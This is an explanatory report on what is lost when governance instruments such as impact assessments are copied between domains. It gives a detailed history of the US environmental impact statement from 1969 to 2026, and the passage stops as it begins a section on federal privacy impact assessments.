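# What is lost when governance instruments are copied from one technology domain to another

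## What a governance instrument consists of and how copying one can fail

A governance instrument is a standard procedure or document for examining or constraining an organisation's decisions. One example is an audit, and another is an impact assessment, a study of what a project may do to people or the environment, normally made before a decision. Governments and companies often govern a new technology with an instrument from an older field. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to write an environmental impact statement (EIS), a detailed report on likely effects, before major actions that significantly affect the environment. Officials later adapted the idea to government information systems, as the privacy impact assessment, and then to software that makes or supports decisions about people, as the algorithmic impact assessment. Companies that develop advanced AI have borrowed graded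 safety levels from biology laboratories and the safety case from hazardous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A copied instrument can fail because it lacks something that helped the original work, which is a loss in transfer. It can also fail because it reproduces a fault in the original, which is an inherited weakness. Anyone repairing the copy needs to know which problem it has, because restoring the missing part fixes only a loss in transfer.

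Documents with the same name can do very different things. One example comes from Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues that compares impact assessments across several fields. In 2020 a US federal judge found the environmental assessment of the Dakota Access oil pipeline inadequate and ordered the line to shut down. An appeals court lifted the shutdown but upheld the order for a fuller study. The agency that had approved the crossing could not treat its assessment as final, because a court could reopen it.

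The other example is the human rights impact assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in Myanmar, from which over half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility interviewed Facebook staff and roughly 60 affected people and other stakeholders. Its recommendations included a stand-alone human rights policy. Facebook had already made the decisions under study by the time of the assessment, which does not contain the word "refugee". Nobody outside Facebook could make the company act on it.

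### The ten components

Data & Society examined five kinds of impact assessment (environmental, fiscal, privacy, data protection and human rights) and found the same ten components in each. A gas project in Wyoming shows how they fit together. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of methane wells across 1,840 acres of federal land. Anadarko was the actor, the party that must account for its plans. The Bureau of Land Management, which could refuse the permit, was the forum, the body that the actor answers to and that can demand changes. Federal ownership of the land was the trigger, which is whatever makes an assessment compulsory.

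Anadarko hired a consultancy to do the assessment. The consultancy's fieldworkers recorded the state of the air, soil and water, looked for endangered species and archaeological remains, and compared the drilling plan with a smaller plan and with no drilling at all. The result was an environmental assessment, a shorter study than an EIS under the same law. The Bureau published it, took public comments, and issued the permit.

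The table follows Data & Society's list, with "trigger" in place of the report's "catalyzing event".

| Component | What it settles | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm gives the assessment its standing | The law is vague, or nobody has the staff and money to carry it out |
| Actor and forum | Who must account for the project, and to whom | Both are the same organisation, or the forum cannot compel change |
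| Trigger | When an assessment becomes compulsory | Broad exemptions invite evasion, or the duty arises too late to alter the design |
| Time frame | Whether the study comes before or after the event, and whether anyone repeats it | The design is still unsettled, or the harm has already happened |
| Public access | Who can read the study | Secrecy, or language that only specialists understand |
| Public consultation | Who can contribute | Comments have no effect, or the people most at risk cannot take part |
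| Method | How assessors foresee effects | A checklist replaces any look at the world outside the office |
| Assessors | Who does the study | They depend on the client's goodwill, or cannot see the full design |
| Impacts | What assessors measure, and against what baseline | Some harms do not fit the common measure |
| Harms and redress | What people suffer and what they can do about it | Nobody assessed the harm, and those who suffer it have no way to report it |

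The forum is the most important part of this scheme. Data & Society uses the scholar Mark Bovens's idea of accountability, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. Voluntary audits and promises of transparency can be useful, but they do not meet that standard because the same people act and judge. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that assessing an algorithm creates no accountability unless the methods go before a forum that can mandate changes or provide a remedy.

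Real forums vary in how much authority they have. When the Californian city of Menlo Park studied how a new development would affect its budget in 2016, the council weighed the developer's proposal, but residents who disliked the decision could only vote against council members at the next election. An agency that writes a privacy impact assessment for its own system faces no single body with authority over the result. A forum can also give up its role by requiring companies to prove compliance but letting them decide what counts as proof. *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (Moss, Singh and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a greater danger than self-assessment itself, the worst case being that companies "get to choose the metrics".

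The ten components describe an instrument but do not show which parts make it work. Moss and colleagues derived them from statutes, regulations, sample reports and the scholarly literature. They did not measure each component's effect, and they decline to recommend any particular arrangement. The claim that the forum matters most therefore rests on what accountability means, and it needs testing against cases.

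### Impacts and harms

An assessment measures impacts, which are distinct from the harms people suffer. In Data & Society's example, a hiring algorithm makes errors at different rates for men and women. The impact is the difference in error rates, and the harm is that somebody unfairly misses out on a job. An analyst can calculate the error rates from a spreadsheet but can't learn from them how long the rejected applicant stayed out of work or whether other employers used the same software.

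Some harms do not show up in an error rate. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it matches the wrong face, and better accuracy would help. But it can also deter people from attending a protest even when it works exactly as its makers intended.

Metcalf and colleagues describe impacts as proxies for harms. Assessors need these proxies because harms depend on each person's circumstances, while a standard measure lets different specialists and officials discuss the same thing. However, an organisation can improve its results on the measure without reducing the harm.

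The original instrument also has this gap between impact and harm. An environmental assessment estimates how much pollutant will enter a river, but does not directly measure the illness or spoiled crops that may follow. The algorithmic version therefore inherited part of this weakness. But environmental assessors can draw on a long chain of research to connect impacts to harms. Metcalf and colleagues give the example of a toxin: chemists know how it moves through groundwater, clinicians know what it does to the body, and developmental psychologists know how exposed children learn. Assessors of algorithms adopted the proxy without an equally settled body of research to support it, and that part of the problem comes from copying the instrument into a new domain.

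### Why a copy can keep the form and lose the function

The political scientists Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, define policy transfer as using knowledge about policies, institutions or ideas from one political setting to develop them in another. They distinguish three ways it can lead to failure. A transfer is uninformed when the borrowers know too little about how the policy works at its source. It is incomplete when they leave out an element that made the policy succeed there. It is inappropriate when they overlook economic, social, political or ideological differences between the two settings.

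The same distinctions apply to borrowing between technologies. A version of the EIS with no court behind it would be an incomplete transfer. A faithful version, courts included, might still be inappropriate for software that changes every week, whereas a dam stays roughly as its assessors studied it. If Dolowitz and Marsh are right, a weak copy should improve once its makers restore the missing element or adapt the procedure to its new setting. A copy may also fail only in part, doing one of the original's jobs but not another. Stone (2017), in *The Transfer of Policy Failure*, considers partial failure and limited success, and treats faulty transfer as one source of failure among others.

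A copied instrument can also change little in practice even when everyone involved understands the original well. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many offices and procedures because society regards them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the work improves. These procedures often conflict with the practical demands of the job, so organisations keep them on paper and carry on working much as before, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. When the procedure is a legal duty, the result is symbolic compliance, or box-ticking.

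Decoupling should be worst where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan observe that a customer or a government can inspect a car and reject it, but nobody can so easily discredit a high school graduate. Under their theory, we would expect organisations to have near-identical documents but very different practices, few figures on results (they wrote that hospitals try to ignore their cure rates), and largely ceremonial inspections. They did not consider this fraud. Staff who believe in the official structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well, so a document with little effect on practice does not prove that the work is careless.

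This doesn't explain why so many organisations settle on the same form. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983), DiMaggio and Powell named three pressures that make organisations in a field grow alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members bring the same training and standards wherever they work. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate each other, which DiMaggio and Powell expected to happen most where goals are ambiguous and the technology is poorly understood. On this view, an instrument may spread fastest when nobody knows whether it works, in which case its popularity is poor evidence of its value.

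Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, tested how uncertainty affected which investment banks companies hired to advise on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Uncertainty strengthened the tendency to copy the most common choice and, to some extent, the choices of companies with particular traits, but not the tendency to copy choices that had turned out well. Companies copied successful choices only when the outcomes were highly conspicuous. Hiring a bank is very different from adopting a safety procedure, but the finding supports the suspicion that uncertain organisations copy common choices more readily than successful ones.

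This whole line of research warrants caution because, as Beckert (2010) points out, it concentrates on how institutions become alike and neglects how they diverge. Copies of the same instrument may well diverge, and some may improve on the original.

Lauren Edelman's research on employment law suggests that a forum may come to approve the symbolic compliance it ought to catch. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, examines how judges treated grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and similar structures in 1,024 US federal opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Employers adopted these structures as signs of fair management, and over the period judges increasingly accepted their presence as evidence that an employer had complied with the law. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is meant to regulate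 end up shaping what it requires. It is strongest where the statute is ambiguous, where no clear measure of outcomes exists, and where lawyers and other intermediaries interpret the rules for their employers.

If the theory also holds for impact assessments, courts and regulators will gradually stop asking whether an assessment was any good and ask only whether one exists. Albiston (2019), in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, notes that Edelman's work leaves open the important question of when symbolic structures might be effective. For example, an office that a company opened for show could become effective if a determined person later takes charge of it.

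The accounting scholar Michael Power reached a related conclusion about audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors cannot examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its systems of control, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people. Power's argument implies that organisations will reorganise around what auditors can check, and that after a scandal people will demand more auditing but rarely question auditing itself.

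These theories differ most on how to prevent a failed copy. According to Dolowitz and Marsh, better knowledge of the original should produce a better copy, but for Meyer and Rowan it need not, because a hollow procedure already gives the organisation the legitimacy it wanted. Edelman's findings cast doubt on another common remedy, adding a court or regulator, unless that body checks what the organisation does as well as its paperwork.

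### Comparing a copy with its original

Telling these explanations apart requires comparing the copy with its source on each of the ten components. The copyists may have carried a component over, lost it, added it, or been unable to copy it because the original never had it.

A feature's effect in the original field matters as much as whether the feature appears in the text. If a requirement to consult the public changed projects in the original field but changes nothing in the new one, that counts as a loss in transfer, even though the wording survived. If consultation was already a formality in the original field, the copy inherited that weakness.

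The easiest mistake in judging a copied instrument is to count as lost a feature that the original never had. The US law on environmental impact assessment requires agencies to study environmental damage but not to avoid it. An algorithmic impact assessment that cannot stop a harmful system has therefore not lost a veto through copying, though there may be a good case for a stronger law. Similarly, instruments copied from engineering may never have included public consultation. Features added during copying need the same scrutiny as those left out. A numerical score, for example, can make it clearer when a requirement applies, but it can also lead an organisation to aim for a particular score.

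### What the evidence can show

Comparing statutes and guidance shows which features an instrument has on paper. It can show, for example, that a copy lacks the original's outside forum, but not whether that forum did much good.

Counts of completed assessments show whether organisations carry out an assessment when the trigger requires one. They show little else, because under decoupling every organisation could file its document on time without changing any decision.

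Paired cases reveal more about causes. The US State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, for example, wrote very different privacy impact assessments under the same statute, so the wording of the law can't explain the difference. Differences in the agencies' staff, leadership or outside attention still could.

Court records show a forum at work and give its reasons, but they cover only the disputes that somebody had the money and legal standing to bring. If Edelman and colleagues are right about judicial deference, a ruling that an assessment was adequate may also reflect the judge's habit of deferring more than the quality of the assessment.

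None of this shows directly what would have happened without the instrument. An agency that writes a careful assessment and then changes its plans might have changed them anyway because it is a careful agency. The same difficulty arises within impact assessments, because assessors measure a project against an imagined world in which nobody builds it, which Metcalf and colleagues call "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor". The record was especially thin for algorithms at the start of the decade, when Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, found a lack of empirical evidence on how, or whether, such assessments would become effective.

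The gaps in the record also hide both successes and failures, so they can make an instrument look worse or better than it is. A developer who drops a bad plan early, knowing that an assessment would expose it, leaves no document of that success. An organisation whose assessments change nothing has little reason to collect figures that would show this.

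## The environmental impact statement, 1969 to 2026

The environmental impact statement (EIS) entered American law as a late addition to a short statute, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Congress passed it in December 1969, and President Richard Nixon signed it on January 1, 1970. Much of the Act declares goals, among them "productive harmony" between people and nature. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University who advised the Senate on the bill, argued that the law should also make agencies act on its goals. Section 102(2)(C) does this by requiring the "detailed statement" that became known as the EIS.

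An earlier version of the bill had called for environmental "findings", and Congress spent little time on what a statement should contain. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) reports that nobody in the debates mentioned that courts might review the statements. The law's original wording, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy*, listed five topics: the project's environmental impact, its unavoidable damage, the alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible use of resources.

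The responsible official had to consult expert agencies and make the statement public, but nobody was responsible for judging its quality. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, notes that at first there were no rules on how to comply with the Act and no agency had authority to enforce it. Early statements were thin. State highway departments drafted 423 of them between June and August 1971, and most were under 15 pages long.

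### From proposal to lawsuit

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that the same Act created, issued binding rules for all agencies. Agencies followed them, with some revisions, until 2025.

A railway project in Utah illustrates the steps. Kranz and Perls explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (2025) that a railway company and a coalition of seven counties wanted to lay 88 miles of track so that crude oil from the Uinta Basin could reach refineries on the Gulf Coast. The project needed permission from the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency.

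That permission triggered NEPA, which applies to federal actions and so reaches a private project only through a federal permit, federal money or other federal control. An agency first checks whether the action belongs to a type that normally does little harm, such as road repairs. If it does, the agency applies a categorical exclusion, which requires little further writing. If the agency can't tell whether the effects will be significant, it prepares an environmental assessment, the shorter study that Anadarko's wells in Wyoming received. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact, which closes the review, or to a full EIS. The Council estimates that exclusions make up about 95% of all reviews and full statements less than 1%.

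For a full EIS, the agency publishes a notice of intent and begins scoping, asking the public and other agencies what the study should cover. Scoping sets the study's limits in space and time, and so determines which harms it can cover. In Utah, the Board examined the construction and running of the railway and estimated the greenhouse gas emissions that might come from the oil, but it did not analyse in detail the effects of more drilling in the basin or more refining elsewhere.

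Next, the agency compares the proposal with reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. In its 1978 rules, the Council called this comparison the heart of the statement. Without it, an agency could accurately describe the damage from a new road and never reveal that widening the old one would meet the same need.

The agency publishes a draft, invites comments, and then issues a final statement that responds to them. The Board finished its statement in August 2021. It ran to 3,600 pages, according to The National Law Review's *A "Course Correction" for NEPA* (2025). The agency completes the process with a record of decision, in which it names the option it has chosen, the option that would be best for the environment, and the measures it will take to reduce harm.

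Opponents can then go to federal court. NEPA gives them no right to sue, so they usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that allows courts to set aside arbitrary or unlawful agency decisions. Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups challenged the railway, and in 2023 an appeals court cancelled the approval and sent the matter back to the Board.

The railway therefore had two forums. The Board could refuse the builders permission, and the court could make the Board redo its work. The court mattered more to the history of the EIS because agencies often favour, and in many cases propose, the projects they review.

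### How courts gave the statement its force

The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, responded to NEPA with rules that let its licensing boards ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland sued, and in 1971 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the Commission. Section 102 requires agencies to comply "to the fullest extent possible", which the judges treated as a strict duty, adding that Congress "did not intend the Act to be a paper tiger". They left the final choice about a project to the agency but would check closely whether it had followed the procedure.

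A district court in Arkansas went further in the same year. It stopped construction of the Gillham Dam because the Army Corps of Engineers, which was building it, had not properly assessed the alternatives. The court also required the Corps to include its opponents' criticisms in the statement, so an agency could no longer present only its own view. By March 1973, opponents had filed 363 lawsuits under NEPA and courts had issued 51 injunctions ordering work to stop.

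An injunction under NEPA rarely ends a project, since the agency can correct its study and try again. But delay is expensive, and the project may lose funding or political support in the meantime. Opponents could use the threat of delay to bargain for a better design, even though no court would impose that design on the agency.

The Supreme Court set the limits of this power in two later cases. In *Strycker's Bay* (1980), the federal housing department had supported a building for low-income tenants on a site in Manhattan. An appeals court ruled that the department should have given environmental concerns decisive weight. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that NEPA requires nothing more once an agency has considered the environmental consequences.

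*Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989) concerned a Forest Service study of a ski resort planned on national forest land in Washington State, where development threatened a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court held that the agency had to discuss ways to reduce the harm but did not have to adopt any of them, or even complete a plan for doing so. The Court wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire herd would be lost.

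Behimer and Courchesne's *NEPA Without CEQ* states that no court has ever overturned an agency's final choice on its merits under NEPA. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the Supreme Court has never ruled for a challenger in a NEPA case. Lower courts therefore did nearly all of the enforcing, and the Supreme Court could still restrict them.

Somebody who copied section 102 word for word in 1970 would have copied only a duty to write a report. That duty had force because an older law let people challenge government decisions, and because some groups had lawyers who could use that law. A copy could therefore reproduce every heading of the EIS and still lose the forum for such challenges, which section 102 did not contain.

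### How the statement changed decisions

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor explained how a procedure without a veto could still affect what agencies built. He examined the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, which both needed biologists and other specialists to write their impact statements. These newcomers had little power of their own in organisations run by engineers or foresters. But if a manager ignored a biologist's warning, an outside group might spot the problem and sue, so the biologist could present a change of plan as a way to avoid a lawsuit. The specialists' published analysis also gave outside groups facts they could not easily have collected themselves.

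If Taylor was right, removing either group should weaken the other. An agency can quietly overrule specialists who have no outside allies, and outside critics struggle to challenge a project when nobody inside the agency has collected the facts. But Taylor based the theory on two agencies in the Act's first decade, both with determined opponents. Agencies that attract less attention may behave differently.

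An unpublished dissertation that Bennon and Wilson mention offers some support. It found that the Corps put more than twice as much effort into statements for controversial projects as into those for uncontroversial ones, and that districts that had faced NEPA lawsuits worked harder on their statements than the average district. This shows that the threat of a lawsuit affected how agencies worked, but extra effort does not always produce a better decision.

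The Council marked the Act's 25th anniversary with a study of its effectiveness, *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997). It consulted 11 groups of people with experience of the law, including its original drafters, federal and state officials, academics, businesses and environmental organisations. The Council did not compare similar projects with and without an EIS, and it was assessing a system it oversaw, so the study is better evidence of these people's opinions than of the Act's effects.

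Participants credited NEPA with opening agencies to the public and making them consider the consequences before acting. Agencies sometimes discovered that a proposal would do harm and changed or abandoned it. James Watkins, energy secretary from 1989 to 1993, told Congress that NEPA had protected his department from pressure to choose the wrong technology for making tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. But Watkins had first found that the process wasn't giving senior managers the information they needed. He made the officials who proposed a project personally responsible for the quality of its assessment.

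Many agencies had no official like Watkins. Participants said that reviews often began after managers had effectively decided and the useful alternatives were gone. Officials frequently treated the EIS as a compliance requirement, and the Council concluded that agencies had spent millions of dollars on documents that had little effect on decisions. Agencies also examined individual projects in minute detail but almost ignored NEPA when they set the policies behind those projects. Symbolic compliance therefore existed under the original instrument, even though courts could review agencies' compliance.

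A long environmental study can fail to produce a good choice. Connecticut began work on the EIS for a highway in 1973 and spent 12 years on it, but still preferred a new 12-mile expressway that would fill 77 acres of wetlands. In 1989 the Army Corps of Engineers refused a permit under a separate law on water pollution, partly because the state could widen the existing road with less damage. The state changed course only when an agency with the power to refuse the project did so. Some of NEPA's apparent successes may similarly depend on other environmental laws.

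### Escaping the full statement

Agencies produced about 2,000 draft, revised and final environmental impact statements in 1973, but an average of 508 a year between 1990 and 1995. By 1993 they were writing around 50,000 of the shorter environmental assessments a year, and many agencies did not invite public comment on them.

Agencies often found a significant impact during the shorter assessment and promised measures to reduce it, such as replacing a wetland or moving a road. They could then issue a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact and avoid the full EIS. Some participants in the Council's study saw this as a sensible use of NEPA. Others objected that the public had less chance to take part, that agencies considered fewer alternatives, and that nobody reliably checked whether the promised measures happened.

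Karkkainen (2002) argued in *Toward a smarter NEPA* that NEPA's reliance on prediction made impact statements long and led agencies to try to avoid writing them. Forecasts of environmental effects are always uncertain, so opponents can always dispute them. Agencies add material to protect themselves in court, and the resulting documents are large, expensive and uninformative.

But the burden of writing an EIS is also useful, because it makes the EIS what Karkkainen calls a "penalty default", a standard outcome so unpleasant that people change their behaviour to escape it. An agency that wants to avoid writing a full EIS has a reason to reduce a project's harm until it no longer needs one. On this view, the requirement may do more good when an agency avoids an EIS in this way than when it writes one that nobody reads.

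NEPA doesn't require agencies to monitor projects after approval, so nobody can confirm how much good it does. An agency may find a project harmless because of a promised wetland, and that finding stays on file even if the wetland never grows. The Council's study had already reported that most agencies did not collect long-term data on the effects of their projects. Karkkainen proposed making follow-up compulsory and letting agencies adjust projects as results came in.

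The Council's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011) accepted mitigated findings but asked agencies to commit publicly to the mitigation measures, fund them and monitor the important ones. The guidance was not binding, and an agency whose measures failed did not have to restart its review. Anyone who later copied the EIS without adding a duty to monitor inherited this weakness.

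### Length, delay and litigation

Long statements were already a problem in 1978, when the Council on Environmental Quality's rules set a normal limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. The Council also wanted them to be "analytic rather than encyclopedic". Agencies routinely exceeded the limits, and the Utah railway's statement was 12 times the 300-page limit.

Bennon and Wilson trace much of this growth to how judges reviewed the documents. Courts usually deferred to an agency's scientific conclusions but were stricter about subjects it had left out. Opponents therefore looked for a missing impact or alternative, and agencies tried to include everything, a practice known as litigation-proofing. This case fits Michael Power's argument that organisations rearrange themselves around what auditors can check. Court review made agencies take the statement seriously, but it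 also gave them a reason to write one that few people could use.

*The Future of NEPA Review* (Page, Pidot and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that put the average time to complete an EIS at 4.2 years for statements finished between 2007 and 2010, and at 5.1 years in a report covering 2016. More recent reports show that the average has fallen by many months. None of these averages measures the delay that NEPA caused. A highway may have to satisfy 30 to 40 legal requirements and involve as many as 30 agencies, and its planners may also be waiting for money.

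Better coordination can save much of this time without weakening the review. In 1992 Pennsylvania's transport department brought the agencies together early on three highway projects. It cut approval time by nearly 70% from an average of 5.6 years, and saved $119 million.

Some of the best figures on litigation come from Bennon and Wilson, who examined 355 large transport and energy projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and 2018. They found that 28% of the projects faced a lawsuit before development, and that 89% of those lawsuits included a claim under NEPA.

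| Type of project | Share facing a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Solar energy | Nearly two-thirds |
| Pipelines | 50% |
| Wind energy | 38% |
| Transmission lines | 31% |
| All 355 projects | 28% |

The solar figure is awkward for NEPA's supporters because opponents are using an environmental law against clean energy. But the figures alone don't show that lawsuits stopped good projects. The energy sectors with more private finance had more lawsuits and cancellations than transport, yet they also had shorter reviews and completed a larger share of their projects.

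The Regulatory Transparency Project, which publishes critiques of federal regulation, argues that NEPA commonly delays projects needing an EIS by five years or more. It also points out that federal agencies had to complete 192,707 NEPA reviews for the 2009 economic stimulus law. Only 841 of those, less than half of one percent, were full statements, so the total is a poor measure of the typical burden.

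Defenders reply that lawsuits are rare and often justified. Bennon and Wilson cite Ruple and Race, who reviewed 1,499 federal court cases and concluded that the burden of litigation may be overstated, and Adelman and Glicksman, who found little evidence that litigation was out of control. These findings are compatible with the 28% rate because most federal actions receive a categorical exclusion and never go to court, while a pipeline or a large solar farm runs a serious risk of a lawsuit.

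The two sides still disagree about what the delay achieves, because there is little evidence of the damage that agencies avoided for fear of a lawsuit. Even a failed lawsuit may have led to changes in the project while the case was pending. The evidence supports faster reviews and shorter documents, but it doesn't show that agencies would protect the environment equally well without the threat of lawsuits.

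### What happened when others copied it

By the Council's count in 1997, more than 25 US states and over 80 countries had copied NEPA in some form, and the World Bank had used it as a model. These copies are a rough test of what the original depended on. A dam in Canada raises much the same scientific questions as a dam in Arkansas, so differences in results are more likely to come from institutions than from the technology. But countries also differ in wealth, politics and the freedom to protest.

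California passed a stronger law in 1970. Its agencies must adopt feasible ways of reducing significant harm unless they formally find that other benefits outweigh the harm, and since 1989 they have also had to monitor the measures they adopt. The federal model lacked both requirements. Like the federal law, California's has drawn complaints about cost and delay, especially over housing.

Canada began with a weaker instrument, a 1973 cabinet policy on environmental assessment that officials did not regard as enforceable law. The government issued formal guidelines in 1984. A federal court held in 1989 that they were binding, and the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed this in 1992 in a case about the Oldman River dam in Alberta. The courts had again supplied a forum that the original design lacked, but Alberta had largely built the dam by then.

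The European Community adopted its first directive on environmental assessment in 1985. The developer had to gather the information, and a public authority decided whether to allow the project. The Netherlands added an independent commission of experts that reviews the quality of assessments and publishes its opinion. The commission cannot veto a project, but a minister who ignores its criticism has to do so in public. In 2014 the European Union revised the directive to require monitoring of projects with significant adverse effects.

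China's environmental impact assessment law, which took effect in 2003, required assessment before construction, but its penalties weakened that requirement. A developer who started without approval was first ordered to complete the assessment late, and faced a fine only after ignoring the order. The maximum fine was 200,000 yuan, which was trivial for a large dam or power station. In 2005 the national environmental agency halted 30 large projects that had started without approval, which showed that it could act when it had political backing. A 2016 amendment removed the option of a late assessment and tied fines to the size of the investment.

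Development banks had to manage without the courts that enforced NEPA. The World Bank adopted an environmental assessment policy in 1989. That year, Congress barred the US representative at the Bank from voting for projects with significant environmental effects unless an assessment had been available for at least 120 days. This pressure from the Bank's largest shareholder partly substituted for the lawsuits used in the United States. In 1993 the Bank created an Inspection Panel to hear complaints from people harmed by its projects. The Panel can investigate whether staff followed the Bank's policies, but it reports to the Bank's board and cannot stop a loan itself.

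International research on effectiveness produced results much like those in the United States. Barry Sadler's 1996 study identified monitoring and follow-up as one of the areas that most needed strengthening. Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues (2004) reviewed the research in *The interminable issue of effectiveness* and concluded that assessments had a fairly limited influence on whether authorities approved projects and how developers designed them, mainly because the assessments were weakly linked to the decisions.

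The copies therefore suggest that an assessment needs someone who can impose consequences for ignoring it, though that need not be a court. Those who copy an instrument can also repair its weaknesses, as California and the European Union did with monitoring. None of the copies solved the problem of timing, since even a strong forum can do little after a developer has poured the concrete.

### The weakening of the original, 2023 to 2026

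Congress made the first major changes to NEPA's text in 2023. The current version of the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, 2025) limits an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity. Appendices don't count, so an agency worried about lawsuits can move material into them. The agency normally has two years to finish the statement. It remains responsible for the contents but must let a project's sponsor write the statement under supervision, which brings NEPA closer to the European law copied from it.

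A sponsor can now ask a court to enforce the deadline. People who think the study is poor get no matching right under the amended Act and must still rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. If Karkkainen's theory is correct, the new limits may also give agencies less reason to reduce harm in order to avoid an EIS, because they make an EIS quicker and cheaper.

In July 2025 Congress added a paid fast track. A sponsor who pays 125% of the expected cost of preparing an EIS receives it within a year of the notice of intent. An earlier House version would have barred courts from reviewing the resulting documents, but the final law left this out.

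The Council's rules ended in the same period. They rested on a 1977 order by President Jimmy Carter, because NEPA itself did not clearly authorise the Council to make binding rules. In 2024 a panel of the D.C. Circuit declared the rules invalid for that reason, although neither side had raised the question. President Donald Trump revoked Carter's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the Council withdrew its rules effective April 11.

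The loss of the Council's rules matters because they, not the Act, contained much of the familiar procedure. The Act requires an agency to ask for comments when it announces an EIS, but it doesn't mention publishing a draft for comment. The Council advised agencies to seek public comment only where the law required it and to avoid analysing cumulative effects, the combined harm from many projects.

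Behimer and Courchesne report that the Departments of Agriculture and Defense replaced their agencies' separate rules with more general ones, while the Interior Department moved most of its procedures into a handbook. Interior also announced that it would complete statements for some energy projects in 28 days. Nobody could write a statement anywhere near as long as the Utah railway's 3,600 pages in that time, and the public would have little opportunity to respond even to a much shorter one.

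The most important court ruling concerned the railway itself. On May 29, 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court restored the Board's approval of its EIS by eight votes to none. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that courts must give agencies substantial deference on how much detail a statement needs, which alternatives are feasible and how far to trace indirect effects. An agency need not study the effects of separate projects, such as the oil wells that the railway would serve. *The Supreme Court Issues a Major Course Correction* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, quotes the majority's description of NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

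Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on narrower grounds. In their view, the Board had no authority to reject a railway because of what its trains would carry, so it did not need to study the consequences of carrying that cargo.

The majority also weakened the remedy. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* explains that a court doesn't always have to cancel a project's approval while the agency repairs a defective statement. Opponents may then win their case without delaying the project, and delay had been their main source of bargaining power.

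Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. In the discussion by Page and colleagues, Justin Pidot, a former general counsel of the Council, suggested that it might be minor compared with the actions of Congress and the president, since the Supreme Court had long told judges to defer. Fred Wagner, who represented the winning side, expected courts to cite it for decades. Kirti Datla, who represented the environmental groups, complained that the Court had not identified any point on which the appeals court was too strict. James McElfish noted that older rulings requiring a "hard look" at environmental effects still stand.

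The first decisions afterwards suggest that the courts had become a weaker forum for challenging environmental reviews but were still available. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent the approval of an oil project in Alaska back to the agency for more work on alternatives but left the approval in force. In another case, a judge in Oregon found NEPA violations but refused to issue an injunction. Several other courts upheld the agency.

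Supporters of the ruling expect shorter documents and faster construction. That is plausible, because an agency that trusts judges to defer has less need to write documents that can withstand a lawsuit. But Taylor's account suggests that an agency's biologists may find it harder to win changes if their managers no longer fear being sued. Kranz and Perls add that agencies that cut public comment too far could provoke more lawsuits and delay their projects.

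In late 2026 agencies must still prepare a detailed statement for major actions with significant effects, and opponents can still challenge it. But agencies no longer share a binding set of rules, and judges have less room to send their work back. The amended Act also does not require anyone to check after construction whether the predictions were right, so the environmental effects of these changes will be hard to measure.

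## Privacy impact assessments in the US government, 1973 to 2026

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) studies how a planned information system will affect people's privacy. US federal agencies have had to write them since April 2003, but the idea is older. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US health department proposed that anyone planning a new system of personal data first answer a set of questions, including whether they could achieve the same purpose without the data. At about the same time, the computer scientist Lance Hoffman helped write an ordinance for Berkeley, California, that required a privacy impact assessment. In 1977 a federal commission complained that the law offered no way to ask whether a record-keeping system should exist at all, but nobody in government took up its recommendation.

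Roger Clarke, the Australian privacy consultant who collected these early examples, traces the PIA to technology assessment and the environmental impact statement in *Privacy impact assessment* (2009). Technology assessment was the work of a congressional office that studied the likely effects of new technologies from 1972 to 1995.

Early supporters wrote of a "privacy impact statement", adapting the term from the environmental impact statement. By the mid-1990s, privacy commissioners and consultants in Canada, New Zealand and Australia preferred "assessment", partly to avoid a weakness they had noticed in the environmental version. People living near large projects had become cynical about a law that a developer could satisfy by producing a document. An assessment would include consulting the public, publishing the findings and revising the design, and the document would come at the end.

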